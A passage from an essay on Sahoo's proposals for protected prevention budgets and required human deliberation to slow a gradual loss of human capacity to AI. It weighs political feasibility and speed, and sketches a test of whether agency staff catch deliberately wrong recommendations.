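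Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention that only a supermajority could change and officials couldn't divert in a crisis. He would also require human deliberation for some important decisions, even if it was slower. His simulation suggests that standard safeguards would postpone an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures come from equations about a society nobody has observed, so they are much weaker evidence than comparisons of World3 with real data.

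His proposals also depend on the politicians he describes as short-sighted. They might still adopt them, since Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously. But support for that Act shrank as its requirements grew, and politicians would be most tempted to raid a protected budget during the emergencies it was meant to survive.

Speed is the greater problem for this approach. Binding rules on acid rain and ozone came 13 to 18 years after the first warnings. Anthropic's index went from under 1% to 26% in six months. A change in values that takes a generation could come too late, unless temporary limits slow AI down or AI spreads through the rest of the economy much more slowly than through an AI company.

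Goals written into law can change faster than a whole culture's values. A parliament could give its benefits agency the explicit purpose of ensuring that a person understands each decision and can overturn it. Researchers could then insert wrong recommendations in agencies with and without this purpose, as in the earlier test, and compare how many errors staff catch over five years. If the numbers are the same, the new purpose has not changed how well staff check recommendations in practice.
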